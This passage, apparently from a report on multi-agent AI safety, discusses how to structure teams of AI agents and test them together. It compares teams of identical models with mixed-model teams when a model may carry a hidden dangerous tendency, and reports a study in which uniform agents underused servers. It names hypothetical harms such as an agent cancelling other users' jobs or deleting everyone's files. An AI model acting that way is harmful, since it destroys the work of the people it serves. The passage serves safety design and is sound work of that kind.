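| Developers test the whole group | yes, as a way of finding problems | single agents' results did not predict their teams' results |

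A team can limit how much its agents influence each other's opinions and still make one agent responsible for the result. The safety lead had authority over the finished program and did not need the coders to share its opinions. A team could collect independent judgments first and then let one agent act on them. If everyone also adopts the lead's view, nobody is left to notice the lead's mistakes.

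Tests of a whole group have to use a group as large as the real one, because some problems in the naming game and the computing task appeared or grew worse only in larger groups.

Whether to mix models is the hardest choice. A uniform team is easier to test and predict. If copies of Opus 5 respect other users' jobs, adding agents that cancel them could make the group worse. Suppose that each available model has a 5% chance of some hidden dangerous tendency, independently of the others, and that a developer needs three agents:

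| | Three copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent is dangerous | 5% | 14% |
| Most of the agents are dangerous | 5% | 0.7% |

A group of copies of one model is safer than a mix of different models if one bad agent can do the damage alone, for instance by deleting everyone's files. The mix is safer if nothing happens without a majority vote, but it would help less than the table suggests because models from different companies tend to resemble one another.

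Uniform agents can also get in one another's way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job to run on either of two servers, one that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. All nine read the same correct report that the larger server was working again. In four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose that server, so about six jobs got done and the smaller server went unused.

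Adding a random number to each agent's prompt, with no instruction about its use, raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Giving all nine agents the same number did not have this effect. The numbers made little difference for the other two models in that test. So a developer can sometimes get the variety a task needs by giving copies of one well-tested model different prompts, but this would not remove a bad value that all the copies learned in training.
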